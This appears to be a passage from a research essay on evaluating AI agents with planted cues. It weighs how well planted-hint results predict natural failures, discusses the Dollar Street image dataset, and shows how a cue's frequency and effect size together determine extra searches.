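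Some evidence suggests caution in generalizing from planted cues to natural behavior. In research by Hase and Potts, cited by Karvonen and colleagues, one method of training models to explain their own behavior improved results by 35 points when researchers had planted a hint in the question, but by only 2 points on ordinary benchmark questions. Tools for reading a model's activations had helped in earlier tests with behavior that researchers had trained into a model, but gave no help with naturally occurring behavior. Transfer worked better in the other direction, as models trained to predict the causes of their natural behavior also became better at judging whether a planted hint had changed their answer. These results concern explanations of behavior, so they don't show how well a planted cue predicts an agent's failures.

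Real failures may also have causes other than shortcuts. Bell and colleagues examined Dollar Street, a set of photographs of household objects from around the world. Earlier research had found that image models do worse on homes outside the West. Spurious correlation is probably not the main difficulty, because the dataset has a low $K$, although the gap might look like a shortcut based on familiar surroundings. The method chosen by their recommendation scored 59.3% in the worst region, compared with 58.7% for the method with the best average across benchmarks.

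The harm from a cue also depends on how often it occurs. If [REF] appears in one task out of 1,000 and raises searches by 24 points, it causes about 2.4 extra searches in 10,000 tasks. A common phrase that appears in half of all tasks and raises searches by only 3 points causes 150. A tester who looks only for large effects could therefore overlook the shortcut that causes more extra searches.

None of these experiments tested whether agents with larger cue effects fail more often in deployment. A developer with records of an agent's past work could begin to find out by selecting tasks in which a suspected cue occurred naturally and rerunning them with and without the cue. If the effect is similar to the one measured with planted cues, the planted-cue test is a reasonable guide for that cue and agent.
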